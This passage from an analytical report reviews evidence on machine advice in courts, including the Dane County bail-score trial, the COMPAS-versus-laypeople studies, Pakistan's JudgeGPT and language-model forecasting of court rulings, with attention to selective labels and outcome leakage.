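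The headline percentages are less secure. They depend on jailed defendants behaving like released ones with the same records, and on judges following every recommendation. The worst-case calculation suggests that about half of the gain would remain if the first assumption failed badly, but it can't be used to test the second. The evidence also doesn't support replacing every judge, because one in ten in the mid-Atlantic city did better than the tool, and a court can't yet tell in advance which judges those will be.

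## What happens when judges are given machine advice

The simulated gains in New York depend on judges accepting every recommendation, but real judges are free to reject them. The most direct way to measure the effect of advice is to show it to judges in randomly chosen cases and withhold it in the rest. Researchers did this with the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, in the first randomised trial of an algorithmic risk score in a criminal court.

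### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, court commissioners act as the judges at bail hearings. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, report that a hearing typically lasted three to seven minutes and that a session covered 20 to 40 people. The commissioner could demand cash bail or release someone on a signature bond, a signed promise to return that requires no money up front. Wisconsin has no bail bond companies to put up the money, so a high cash bail could keep a person in jail until the case ended.

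From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the commissioner the printout of scores and recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors couldn't choose which group a case went into, because only the clerk who assigned the numbers knew which came next. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) explains that the commissioner always had other information too, including the arresting officer's sworn account and sometimes what the lawyers said about the person's job, family and record.

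The most detailed analyses use interim data on 1,891 people, counting only each person's first hearing. Commissioners saw the advice in 948 of these hearings but not in the other 943. The analyses pool the commissioners as if they were a single judge.

### Why the missing outcomes cancel

A judge can make two kinds of error here. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who is then rearrested, and researchers can count these from the records. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody can count false positives directly because of selective labels.

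The trial can still show whether advice changed the number of false positives. Everyone who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond received either a signature bond or cash bail, so:

false positives = people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond − those of them who got one

The first quantity is unknown but, as in D'Amour's example, random allocation makes it about the same share of each group. Call that share N. The counts that Imai and colleagues published then give:

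| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond, then rearrested (false negatives) | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, not rearrested | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| False positives | N − 52.4% | N − 53.1% |

False positives fell from 12.6 to 11.9 per cent of hearings if N is 65 per cent, and from 22.6 to 21.9 per cent if N is 75 per cent. The drop is 0.7 points either way because N cancels out when you subtract one column from the other. These figures are shares of all hearings, not false positive rates, which remain unknown for both groups.

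Adding the fall in false negatives gives a total reduction in errors of under two points. Chance could easily produce this, because the margin of error on these raw counts is about seven points in either direction. For missed court dates, the same sum gives a rise in errors of slightly less than one point. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a slightly updated version of the data, adjusted for differences between the people in the two groups, and found no statistically significant change in false negatives, false positives or total errors for rearrest. The interim data therefore show no benefit from the advice, but they can't exclude a moderate benefit or harm.

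### Changed decisions, unchanged outcomes

The judge paid some attention to the printout. According to counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint, the judge's decision differed from what the PSA would have recommended in 284 of 943 hearings (30.1 per cent) without advice and in 232 of 948 (24.5 per cent) with it. The advice therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about one hearing in 18. The judge required cash bail in about a quarter of hearings in both groups, so the advice changed who had to post it more than how many people did.

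The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), covers the whole period and is stronger evidence that outcomes did not change. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 45 per cent got a signature bond when the judge saw the advice, compared with 58 per cent when the judge did not. But across all cases, new criminal activity followed in 28 per cent of those with advice and 27 per cent of those without. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail before trial and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

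Griffin and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they call best guesses. One is that the PSA did not sort people well in Dane County, where those with high scores for failure to appear missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. The other is that cash bail had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, even a perfect forecast could not have helped much, because the choice between them changed few people's behaviour.

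### How the PSA and a language model would have done alone

The PSA did not decide any cases itself, so there is no third group to compare with the other two. But court staff calculated its recommendation for everyone, which shows where it would have departed from the judge. In the hearings without advice, the decisions were:

| | PSA recommended signature bond | PSA recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
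| Judge gave signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Judge demanded cash bail | 89 | 149 |

Nobody knows how many of the 89 people in the bottom left cell would have been rearrested on a signature bond, so the trial gives only a range for the PSA's errors.

Suppose that 70 of the 195 people in the top right cell were rearrested. If the PSA had decided, it would have avoided those 70 false negatives and added 125 false positives. It would also have released the 89 people for whom the judge demanded cash bail against its recommendation. If none of those 89 would have been rearrested, releasing them would remove 89 false positives, and the PSA would make 34 fewer errors than the judge. If all 89 would have been rearrested, the PSA would make 144 more errors than the judge. Either way, false positives go up by at least 36, so we can be sure that the PSA is harsher without knowing whether it makes more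 errors in total. The range is narrower for the hearings with advice, because the judge demanded cash bail against the PSA's recommendation in only 70 of those cases.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge, with generally no significant difference in false negatives. They conclude that the judge was clearly better if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed reoffender. At lower ratios the data don't settle which was better, but the PSA was not clearly better at any ratio they tried. The case against the PSA looks stronger for missed court dates, where the preprint reports that it made significantly more total errors than the judge. That outcome matters because Wisconsin law allows commissioners to set cash bail only as high as necessary to make people return to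 court.

These results may not contradict the study of overrides in a mid-Atlantic city, where 90 per cent of judges did worse than the tool, because that study first adjusted the tool to release as many people as each judge did. The Dane County comparison used the unadjusted recommendations, which called for cash bail in 36 per cent of the hearings where the judge received no advice, while the judge demanded it in 25 per cent. The county chose the rules that turn scores into recommendations, so some of the harshness reflects local policy rather than bad prediction. More lenient rules might have done better, although the weak link between scores and behaviour would have limited the gain.

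Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama3, an open language model from Meta. They gave it the PSA's inputs for each person and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too was harsher than the judge, with more false positives in every subgroup and generally no significant difference in false negatives. But Llama3 dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, and it was not given the officer's account or anything the lawyers said. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a newer model could do with the whole file.

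Advice might still help in some kinds of cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for the best simple rule for when to show the PSA to the judge. Under the rule they found, the judge sees the PSA only when both risk scores are relatively high and the PSA also flags a risk of violence. The estimated reduction in errors from following this rule was only about one percentage point.

### What the trial's error counts leave out

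Cash bail does not always lead to detention. Of the 238 people who had to post it in hearings without advice, 53 were later rearrested, which means many of them must have been released. Some people with signature bonds stayed in jail because of an immigration hold or another case. A false positive in this trial could therefore mean months in jail or a small payment followed by immediate release, and the analysis counts both as the same error.

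Cash bail also counts as correct for the people *Triage Score* calls "hopeless", who would be rearrested either way. If only 5 per cent of people respond to cash bail, most of these "correct" decisions did not prevent a rearrest. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but removing it would require stronger assumptions.

The cancellation works only if the advice affects people's behaviour solely through the judge's choice of bond. Greiner and colleagues report that when a commissioner referred someone for supervision without setting a level, the pretrial services office used the level recommended on the printout in cases with advice and its own judgement in the others. If closer supervision kept people out of trouble, or made the authorities more likely to catch them, N would differ between the two groups and would not cancel exactly. The same commissioners also heard cases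 with and without advice, so they may have learned from the printouts how the PSA weighs a criminal record and applied that in hearings without advice. This would make the advice look less influential than it was.

The trial took place in one county, where about three-quarters of people already got signature bonds. A court that jails many low-risk people would have more room to improve. The analysis also pools the commissioners, so it can't show whether a few of them used the advice well.

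### Why Virginia's judges departed from their scores

A judge may reject a recommendation while agreeing with the prediction behind it. In the early 2000s Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines, partly to divert low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies from jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just on either side of the cutoff for diversion. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Judges were therefore using the scores, but they diverted fewer than half of all the people recommended for diversion.

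Age explains many of the departures. Young people reoffend more, so youth raises their risk scores, but courts have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider the young less blameworthy. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of being locked up would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by 4. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that bail judges are also reluctant to jail the young, and that researchers may therefore have mistaken leniency for bad prediction in studies like the one in New York. This is a reasonable objection to any test that assumes judges consider age only as a sign of risk.

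Other departures are harder to defend. Statewide, the scores did not detectably change racial disparities. But in the courts where the scores had the most influence, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants, partly because judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with high-scoring Black defendants. For sex offences, the guidelines used the scores only to allow longer sentences, yet average sentences fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores may have protected lenient judges from blame, much as Albright argues for bail.

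The published version of Stevenson and Doleac's study (2024) reports no clear drop in reoffending and no detectable fall in incarceration. Poor prediction may be part of the reason. In the earlier version, even a model the researchers built themselves explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in reoffending. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the judges' declining use of the scores should reassure people who worry that judges will defer to machines too readily.

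Studies with weaker designs have found larger effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review by Viljoen and colleagues of 22 observational studies, in which risk tools were associated with 37 per cent lower odds of incarceration and 15 per cent lower odds of reoffending. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. Courts that adopt a tool often make other changes at the same time, as Dane County did when it shortened the wait for a first hearing and expanded text reminders. A before-and-after comparison would include the effects of those changes in its estimate of the tool's effect, whereas in the randomised trial the changes applied to both groups.

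### A writing and research assistant for judges in Pakistan

Machine advice need not be a prediction about a defendant. JudgeGPT is a chatbot for Pakistani trial judges that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 129,000 judgments and statutes. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 judges to three groups:

| | Judges | Average prompts sent |
|---|---|---|
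| JudgeGPT and training in how to use it | 1,197 | about 212 |
| JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law | 180 | about 25 |
| General course only | 182 | no access |

Nearly 60 per cent of the prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided the substance and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, judges asked the chatbot to do more of the judging, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order with little guidance.

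Mehmood and colleagues' main finding is that courts resolved more cases. They could not compare the three groups directly because official statistics count cases by district, not by judge. Instead, they compared districts by the share of judges who had received JudgeGPT and the targeted training in spring 2024. In the median district, where that share was about 20 per cent, they estimate that courts resolved 1,848 more cases in 2024, which is 6.3 per cent of the average district's 29,200.

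This estimate is less reliable than a direct comparison of randomly chosen judges. Judges volunteered for the programme, so a district's share depended on how many signed up as well as on the random draw. Mehmood and colleagues report that districts with different shares looked similar beforehand, which reduces this concern. The effect is also surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole 6.3 per cent increase, those judges on average resolved nearly a third more cases while sending about five prompts a week. Either such light use has a large effect in an overloaded court, or part of the increase came from something else.

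### Checking the quality of rulings without an answer key

Resolving cases faster is no improvement if the rulings get worse. Mehmood and colleagues had no list of correct rulings to check against, so they used two main substitutes to judge the quality of the rulings.

The first measure was the number of appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, which averaged about 19. It fell very slightly in districts with more trained judges, though the fall was not statistically significant after the strictest corrections. This is useful evidence against a large increase in careless rulings. If the extra cases had drawn appeals at twice the usual rate, the overall figure would have risen by about one per 1,000, which the study could have detected.

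But an appeal shows only that someone thought a challenge was worth bringing. A litigant who can't afford a lawyer may accept a bad ruling, and a rich litigant may appeal against a good one. Timing could also make the result look better than it is, because the data include a case resolved in December 2024 but not an appeal filed the following month. The figures cover only appeals within the district courts. Reversals would be more informative, since they show that a second judge disagreed with the first, but Mehmood and colleagues expect to wait several years for enough of them.

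The second substitute was a language model's assessment of the judges' writing. GPT compared opinions that the same judge had written before and after the training, without being told which was which, and chose the better one for clarity, use of the facts, legal reasoning and overall quality. It chose the later opinion in about 59 per cent of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42 per cent for judges without access. The comparison covered only 259 judges, and one of the statistical tests could not rule out that JudgeGPT had no effect.

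To check GPT's grading, two experienced Pakistani lawyers each compared 90 pairs of opinions. Their pooled verdict matched GPT's 70.6 per cent of the time, almost as often as the lawyers agreed with each other (73.0 per cent). This supports using GPT to detect average differences across many opinions, but its verdict on any single pair is weaker evidence, since even the two lawyers disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs.

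The check does not rule out that GPT rates prose more highly when it resembles its own. Judges with JudgeGPT submitted opinions that contained more machine-written text, so this preference could make their opinions seem better than they were. The judges also chose which opinions to submit as part of their courses, and may not have picked typical ones. The most important problem is that a well-written opinion can reach the wrong result. If a judge misreads a land record and then explains the ruling clearly, the opinion could be rated the better one even though the land went to the wrong person.

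## Whether COMPAS predicts better than untrained people

In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel, then an undergraduate at Dartmouth College, and the computer scientist Hany Farid compared people with the risk assessment tool COMPAS by counting how often each was right about the same defendants. Dressel told Route Fifty, in *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018), that people assumed algorithms predicted better than humans but she could find no research proving it.

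Dressel and Farid (2018) concluded that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) reproduced that result, but when they changed the conditions, the algorithms usually predicted more accurately than people.

### Individuals, a crowd and a two-feature model

Dressel and Farid selected 1,000 defendants from ProPublica's Broward County file and recruited 400 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants, with their age, sex, current charge, and adult and juvenile record, and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. After every answer, participants learned whether they had been right and how accurate they had been so far. They earned $1, plus a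 $5 bonus if they got more than 65 per cent right.

On average, participants were right 62 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65 per cent. Bansak (2018) reanalysed the data in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* and found that individual participants' accuracy ranged from 38 to 80 per cent. Twenty people had judged each defendant, so Dressel and Farid also counted the majority vote as a single prediction, which was right 67 per cent of the time. In a second group, who were also told the defendant's race, the majority vote was right 66.5 per cent of the time.

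COMPAS did slightly better than the average participant and no better than the vote. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, point out that its lead over individuals was statistically significant. The individual is the fairer comparison for a judge sitting alone, because courts don't ask 20 people to vote on each defendant. Still, the lead was only three points.

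The majority vote of 20 participants was right 67 per cent of the time. If every participant had an independent 62 per cent chance of being right about each defendant, the majority would have been right about 86 per cent of the time. The lower figure implies that participants tended to be wrong about the same defendants.

Dressel and Farid also fitted a logistic regression to the seven facts in the descriptions. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that the model was right 66.6 per cent of the time, and that a version using only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS. Dressel and Farid contrasted those two inputs with the 137 they said COMPAS used. According to a news article in the AI Incident Database, the company behind COMPAS replied that only six of the 137 are used to calculate the risk score and the rest describe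 a defendant's needs. If so, it is less surprising that a model with two inputs could match COMPAS.

The regression also had an advantage over COMPAS, which is a general product, because Dressel and Farid fitted it to other defendants from the same county. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) cites 2023 research that found that models of reoffending do not transfer well between jurisdictions and need local retraining.

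### What feedback taught the participants

Lin and colleagues recruited 645 people through the same website and gave feedback to a randomly chosen part of the group. They asked for a probability instead of a yes or no, and counted anything above 50 per cent as a prediction of re-arrest. They also varied the base rate. Of the 1,000 Broward County defendants, 48 per cent were re-arrested for some crime, but only 11 per cent for a violent one. The shares of correct predictions were:

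| | Any re-arrest | Re-arrest for violence |
|---|---|---|
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 68% | 89% |
| Predicting that nobody is re-arrested | 52% | 89% |

The left column is close to Dressel and Farid's result, with or without feedback. In the right column, COMPAS beats people without feedback by 29 points and people with feedback by six. The figures for people with feedback cover only their last ten answers, after their learning had leveled off.

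Participants mainly learned the base rate from feedback. They overestimated the risk of violence even though they were repeatedly told how rare it was, a common error known as base rate neglect. Those who got feedback kept finding that people they had flagged were not re-arrested, and they began to flag fewer people. When about half of all defendants reoffend, someone who flags about half of them is not making this mistake, so there is little for feedback to correct.

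An invented participant who judges 100 defendants, 11 of whom will be re-arrested for violence, shows how large the effect can be:

| | Flagged | Flagged and re-arrested | Re-arrested but not flagged | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 43 | 7 | 4 | 60 |
| After feedback | 14 | 4 | 7 | 83 |
| Flagging nobody | 0 | 0 | 11 | 89 |

The participant's accuracy rises by 23 points even though they miss more violent people than before. It would rise further if they flagged nobody. Flagging nobody is also as accurate as COMPAS, so COMPAS's 89 per cent accuracy is weak evidence that it can pick out violent people.

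The mistake Barenstein found in ProPublica's file also inflates the 48 per cent base rate for any re-arrest. At the corrected rate of 36 per cent, someone who predicted that nobody would be re-arrested would be right 64 per cent of the time.

Dressel and Farid collected only yes-or-no answers, so some of their participants' errors may reflect a low bar for saying yes rather than a poor sense of the risk. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021), people recruited online, who judged most cases in under ten seconds, often predicted that someone would be re-arrested even when they put the chance well below 50 per cent.

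Bansak estimated probabilities from those answers as the share of the 20 participants who said yes, and assessed them with the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 for re-arrest, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. The crowd scored 0.240, barely better than the 0.25 from answering 50 per cent every time. A logistic regression and a boosted trees model both did better. But nobody had asked the participants for probabilities. If 20 people each think a defendant has a 60 per cent chance of re-arrest, all 20 will say yes, and the method will record their view as 100 per cent. Some of the overconfidence Bansak found may come from this.

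### More facts about each defendant

To see whether more information helps, Lin and colleagues used records from a different tool, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), which courts use for sentencing and probation. One set covered 311 people under supervision in a midwestern state, of whom 29 per cent were re-arrested. The other covered 1,954 people on probation in a southwestern state, of whom 9 per cent went back to prison or jail. Some participants saw only age, sex and number of past arrests. Others read a paragraph covering ten risk factors, including work, friends and drug use.

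With the short descriptions, people without feedback ranked defendants about as well as a regression did. The longer descriptions barely helped people but did help the regression. The table shows what share of all reoffenders were in the half of the group rated riskiest, when people and the regression had the longer descriptions:

| | Midwestern state | Southwestern state |
|---|---|---|
| People without feedback | 57% | 58% |
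| LSI-R | 62% | 74% |
| Logistic regression | 66% | 80% |
| Choosing at random | 50% | 50% |

Lin and colleagues had expected extra detail to make people's predictions worse, but people failed to use it at all. This failure is a more serious disadvantage than misjudging the base rate, because a court could correct judges' estimates of the base rate by telling them how their past predictions turned out. Lin and colleagues suspect that teaching judges to rank defendants better would be harder.

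The design of an experiment also affects how fair people's predictions look. *The Role of In-Group Bias and Balanced Data* (Biswas, Kolczynska and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that used the Broward County data but showed each participant a set of defendants balanced by race and by whether they had reoffended. The researchers recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants and gave them no feedback. Predictions were less accurate than in earlier surveys but considerably closer to error-rate balance. Both Black and white participants slightly favoured defendants of their own race.

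Biswas and colleagues credit the balanced sets and the lack of feedback for the improvement in fairness. Because they changed both at once, their survey can't show how much each contributed. They also found that a statistical model trained on balanced data was substantially fairer than one trained on unbalanced data, which suggests that the balance mattered.

### Judges and real case files

None of these experiments tested judges. Dressel and Farid argue that this makes it reasonable to give participants feedback. In Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*, Farid says that judges, prosecutors and parole boards gather a lot of information about people over the years, which online participants lack. But people learn to predict from experience only if they find out what happened, and judges often don't find out.

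There is some evidence that professionals share the participants' weaknesses. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite experiments in which judges also neglected base rates. They describe another by Dhami and Ayton, in which a rule that used only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three-quarters of its participants. Lin and colleagues cite several studies in which tools predicted reoffending better than judges and correctional officers did. They also cite a review of 41 studies of various outcomes, which found statistical methods reliably better than human judgment. Dressel and Farid's result is therefore an exception in a long literature, and the feedback and short descriptions their participants received probably explain much of it.

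The online participants may not have been typical laypeople either. Holsinger and colleagues note that the task was advertised as "Predicting Crime", which could have attracted people who knew the subject, and that the bonus gave participants a reason to look up the best predictors. Their suspicion is plausible but untested, because Dressel and Farid did not ask participants about their backgrounds. Several of these critics have spent their careers on risk assessment, though they say they have no ties to COMPAS or its maker.

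A real case file may also contain a victim's statement, a medical history and arguments from both lawyers, much of which has nothing to do with reoffending. By contrast, even Lin and colleagues' longer descriptions included only facts that the LSI-R uses to predict risk. A judge has to pick out the relevant facts, but the experimenters had already done this for the participants, which probably made people look better than they would in court. On the other hand, the participants couldn't see anything that was missing from the data, so the experiments couldn't test the main advantage human judgment might have over a formula.

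The Broward County experiments also leave out defendants who stayed in jail. If judges had jailed the most obviously dangerous people, the remaining defendants would be harder for both people and COMPAS to tell apart.

### How much age and criminal record can predict

People, COMPAS and a two-feature model may have scored about the same because the facts they shared could not support much better predictions. Two defendants with the same age and record look identical to anyone who knows nothing else about them, even if only one will reoffend. Suppose that the available facts sort 1,000 defendants into three groups:

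| | People | Re-arrested | Best prediction for everyone | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, long record | 300 | 216 | Re-arrest | 216 |
| Young with a short record, or older with a long one | 350 | 168 | No re-arrest | 182 |
| Older, short record | 350 | 96 | No re-arrest | 254 |

The best possible method gets 652 right, or about 65 per cent. Neither a more complex model nor a cleverer person can improve on this. A sensible participant who learns that young people with long records are the riskiest will get close to the limit after a few dozen cases. This would also explain why the 20 participants tended to be wrong about the same defendants.

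Research on other datasets also finds that complex models add little. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice* (2022), a systematic review, found that logistic regression predicted reoffending about as well as more complex methods such as random forests. In *Psychological AI*, Gigerenzer (2023) attributes such results to the instability of human behaviour. He argues that complex algorithms do best where the rules stay fixed and data are plentiful, as in chess, but that a few simple cues work about as well for predicting what people will do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest instead that machine learning gains most from rich data such as text or video, and that criminal records reduced to a few columns contain little information it can use.

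If behaviour is too unstable to predict, richer data will not help future tools much, but if the current data are too thin, they will. Lin and colleagues' results somewhat favour the explanation that the data are too thin, since a plain regression ranked people better with ten risk factors than with age, sex and past arrests. In New York, where Kleinberg and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of cases, boosted trees also did better than regression. The limit of roughly 65 per cent therefore applies to a short list of facts about one county's defendants, not to prediction in general. Dressel still objects that tools which are right 65 to 70 per cent of the time are not good enough for decisions about jail, whether or not they predict better than people. A comparison with human accuracy can't settle that objection, because it depends on how much accuracy courts should demand.

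### Language models on the same task

Researchers have since tested language models on similar predictions. In an example from *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o declined to predict whether a defendant charged with drug possession, who had two earlier convictions, would reoffend, and replied with a request for more context. An evaluator has to decide whether to count such a refusal as an error, exclude it or push for an answer, and the measured accuracy depends on that choice.

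When language models do answer, they can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) describes two chains of reasoning that a model produced about one COMPAS defendant. One relied on stereotypes about the defendant's demographic group and concluded high risk, while the other avoided them and concluded low risk.

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tested whether a language model's general knowledge could improve predictions of reoffending in data on defendants assigned to different judges. The model's predictions added nothing to what the recorded facts explained, and those facts, including criminal history, barely predicted reoffending. *AgenticSimLaw* (2026) has several language model agents debate, in a simulated courtroom, whether a young adult will be re-arrested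 within three years. It also gives them a wider range of social and economic facts than the COMPAS data contain. If accuracy is limited by the data, the extra facts should improve predictions more than the debate does.

Newer models are far more capable than GPT-4o, but their predictions are still limited by the information they are given, such as an age and a number of convictions. They have more room to improve on people and checklists when given whole case files, which contain far more information than a points table can use. A fair test would need recent cases, because ProPublica's data has been public since 2016 and a model's training data may include the outcomes.

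## Predicting court rulings and deciding cases by language model

Some researchers ask a language model to predict a court's ruling, then compare the prediction with the actual ruling. Others ask the model to decide the case, which requires a different standard of correctness.

### Forecasting the US Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court mostly reviews the decisions of lower courts, so a forecaster only has to predict whether the justices will reverse or affirm. In *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project*, Ruger, Kim and colleagues (2004) made these predictions in advance for the term that began in October 2002. Their model, a set of simple decision trees, used six facts about each case, such as its subject and the lower court it came from. It predicted 75 per cent of the outcomes correctly. Legal experts, who predicted cases in their own fields and could read whatever they liked, got 59 per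 cent right. The experts did about as well as the model on the votes of individual justices, with 68 per cent correct against the model's 67. A forecaster can do well on votes and badly on outcomes because, in a case decided by five votes to four, a single wrong vote can make the predicted outcome wrong.

Someone who always guessed that the Supreme Court would reverse would usually beat the experts' 59 per cent. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) reports that the Court reversed in 63 per cent of cases over 35 recent terms. The experts also struggled with unanimous decisions, getting the outcome wrong in 34.7 per cent of them, according to *Justice blocks and predictability of US Supreme Court votes* (2012).

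The 2002 model worked only for the nine justices who sat together from 1994 to 2005. Katz and colleagues built one that covers any group of justices and tested it on about 28,000 cases from 1816 to 2015. It is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. To predict each term's decisions, they trained it only on earlier terms. Its inputs included how often each justice had voted to reverse and how far the justice's political leaning was from the lower court's ruling.

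| | Model | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Case outcomes predicted correctly | 70.2% | 67.5% |
| Justices' votes predicted correctly | 71.9% | 66.2% |

The simple rule is to guess whichever result was more common over the previous ten terms. The researchers chose ten because it was close to the best choice in hindsight, which gives the rule an unfair advantage. The model beats the rule on outcomes by fewer than three cases in a hundred. Its lead over the past century was larger, at nearly 5 per cent, but it has done worse against the simple rules since John Roberts became chief justice in 2005.

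One of the model's inputs is the time between the oral argument and the decision, because the quickest decisions are nearly all unanimous. Nobody knows the full delay until the court rules. The reported accuracy therefore seems to apply to forecasts made just before the ruling, which are of little use to someone deciding months earlier whether to settle.

### Facts written after the decision

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. For *Predicting Judicial Decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2016), Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues trained a model on the words and topics in 584 of the court's judgments. The cases concerned inhuman treatment, fair trials and private life, and the court found a violation in half of them. The model predicted the outcome correctly 79 per cent of the time, compared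 with 50 per cent for guessing.

The model read the published judgments with the verdict removed. But the court finishes a judgment's statement of facts when it already knows the outcome. Suppose a prisoner complains about a crowded cell. A court that finds a violation may record that the cell measured three square metres and had no window, while a court that rejects the complaint may write only that the prisoner was unhappy with the conditions. A model can learn to tell these two styles apart, but a lawyer who wants a forecast can't give it either text, because the court hasn't written its judgment yet.

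Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2020) tested similar methods on the same court in *Using Machine Learning to Predict Decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*. Their models averaged 75 per cent accuracy across nine articles of the Convention. Training on older cases and testing on newer ones reduced accuracy to between 58 and 68 per cent. A model given only the judges' surnames reached 65 per cent. Fifty per cent is therefore too low a baseline, since a model can exceed it without any information about what happened to the applicant.

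Medvedeva and colleagues later distinguished forecasting, which uses only material that exists before the ruling, from classifying judgments, which uses text that the court wrote afterwards. In *Legal Judgment Prediction* (2023), Medvedeva and McBride surveyed more than 150 papers and concluded that only about 7 per cent actually predicted court decisions. Classification can help sort an archive or find which facts tend to go with which outcomes, but it can't support a claim that a machine predicts rulings better than lawyers do.

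Information about the outcome can also leak through other inputs. *Justice blocks and predictability of US Supreme Court votes* predicts each justice's vote from the other justices' votes in the same case, and reports better accuracy than legal experts and earlier algorithms. This is a reasonable way to study how the justices divide, but the comparison with the experts is unfair because they had to predict every vote before any were public.

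*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) shows how to avoid these problems. It treats the filing of each document in a lawsuit as a point at which someone might want a forecast, and gives the model only the case as it stood then. It removes the document that records the outcome and everything else filed on or after that date. It trains the model on the 80 per cent of cases that began earliest and tests it on the 20 per cent that began latest.

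A language model's training data may also include the outcome it is asked to predict, as with the COMPAS data. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) asks models to predict how a Supreme Court justice would answer a legal question, and instructs them not to use information from the actual opinion or outcome. But a model can't reliably ignore what it has learned. The study also gives models profiles of the justices that draw only on earlier opinions, but this doesn't remove later information from the model itself.

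### GPT-4o and a war crimes appeal

Researchers can avoid published rulings by writing their own test case, which also lets them change one fact at a time. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn did this with 31 US federal judges and later with 91 law students, using an altered version of a real war crimes appeal. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Unlike the test of Llama3 on bail decisions, theirs included both sides' written arguments as well as the facts.

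The defendant was a military leader who had supported an army that attacked civilians. A trial court had convicted him of aiding its crimes. The issue on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. Some judges received an earlier ruling that this was unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction. Others received a ruling that it was necessary, which favoured reversal. Spamann and Klöhn also varied the defendant's character, which they regarded as legally irrelevant to the appeal. In one version he regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war, and in the other he showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal.

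Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. Their results imply that each group upheld the conviction this often:

| Earlier ruling favoured | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding the conviction | Remorseful | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Upholding the conviction | Unremorseful | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Reversing it | Remorseful | 80% | 83% | 60% |
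| Reversing it | Unremorseful | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The defendant's character affected the judges but had little effect on GPT-4o or the students. Legal scholars call judges formalists if they decide by legal rules alone. Realists argue that judges also respond to fairness, policy and their own views, whatever reasons they give in their written opinions. Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o and the students behaved like formalists, while the judges behaved as realists describe.

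Their description of GPT-4o as applying precedent correctly is generous. When the earlier ruling favoured reversal, GPT-4o still upheld the conviction in about three-quarters of its runs. If following the earlier ruling counts as correct, GPT-4o was right in 61 of 100 runs, the judges in 13 of 31 decisions and the students about two-thirds of the time. But the earlier ruling was persuasive, not binding, so a judge could lawfully depart from it. The experiment therefore measures what influences a decision but cannot show which decisions were right.

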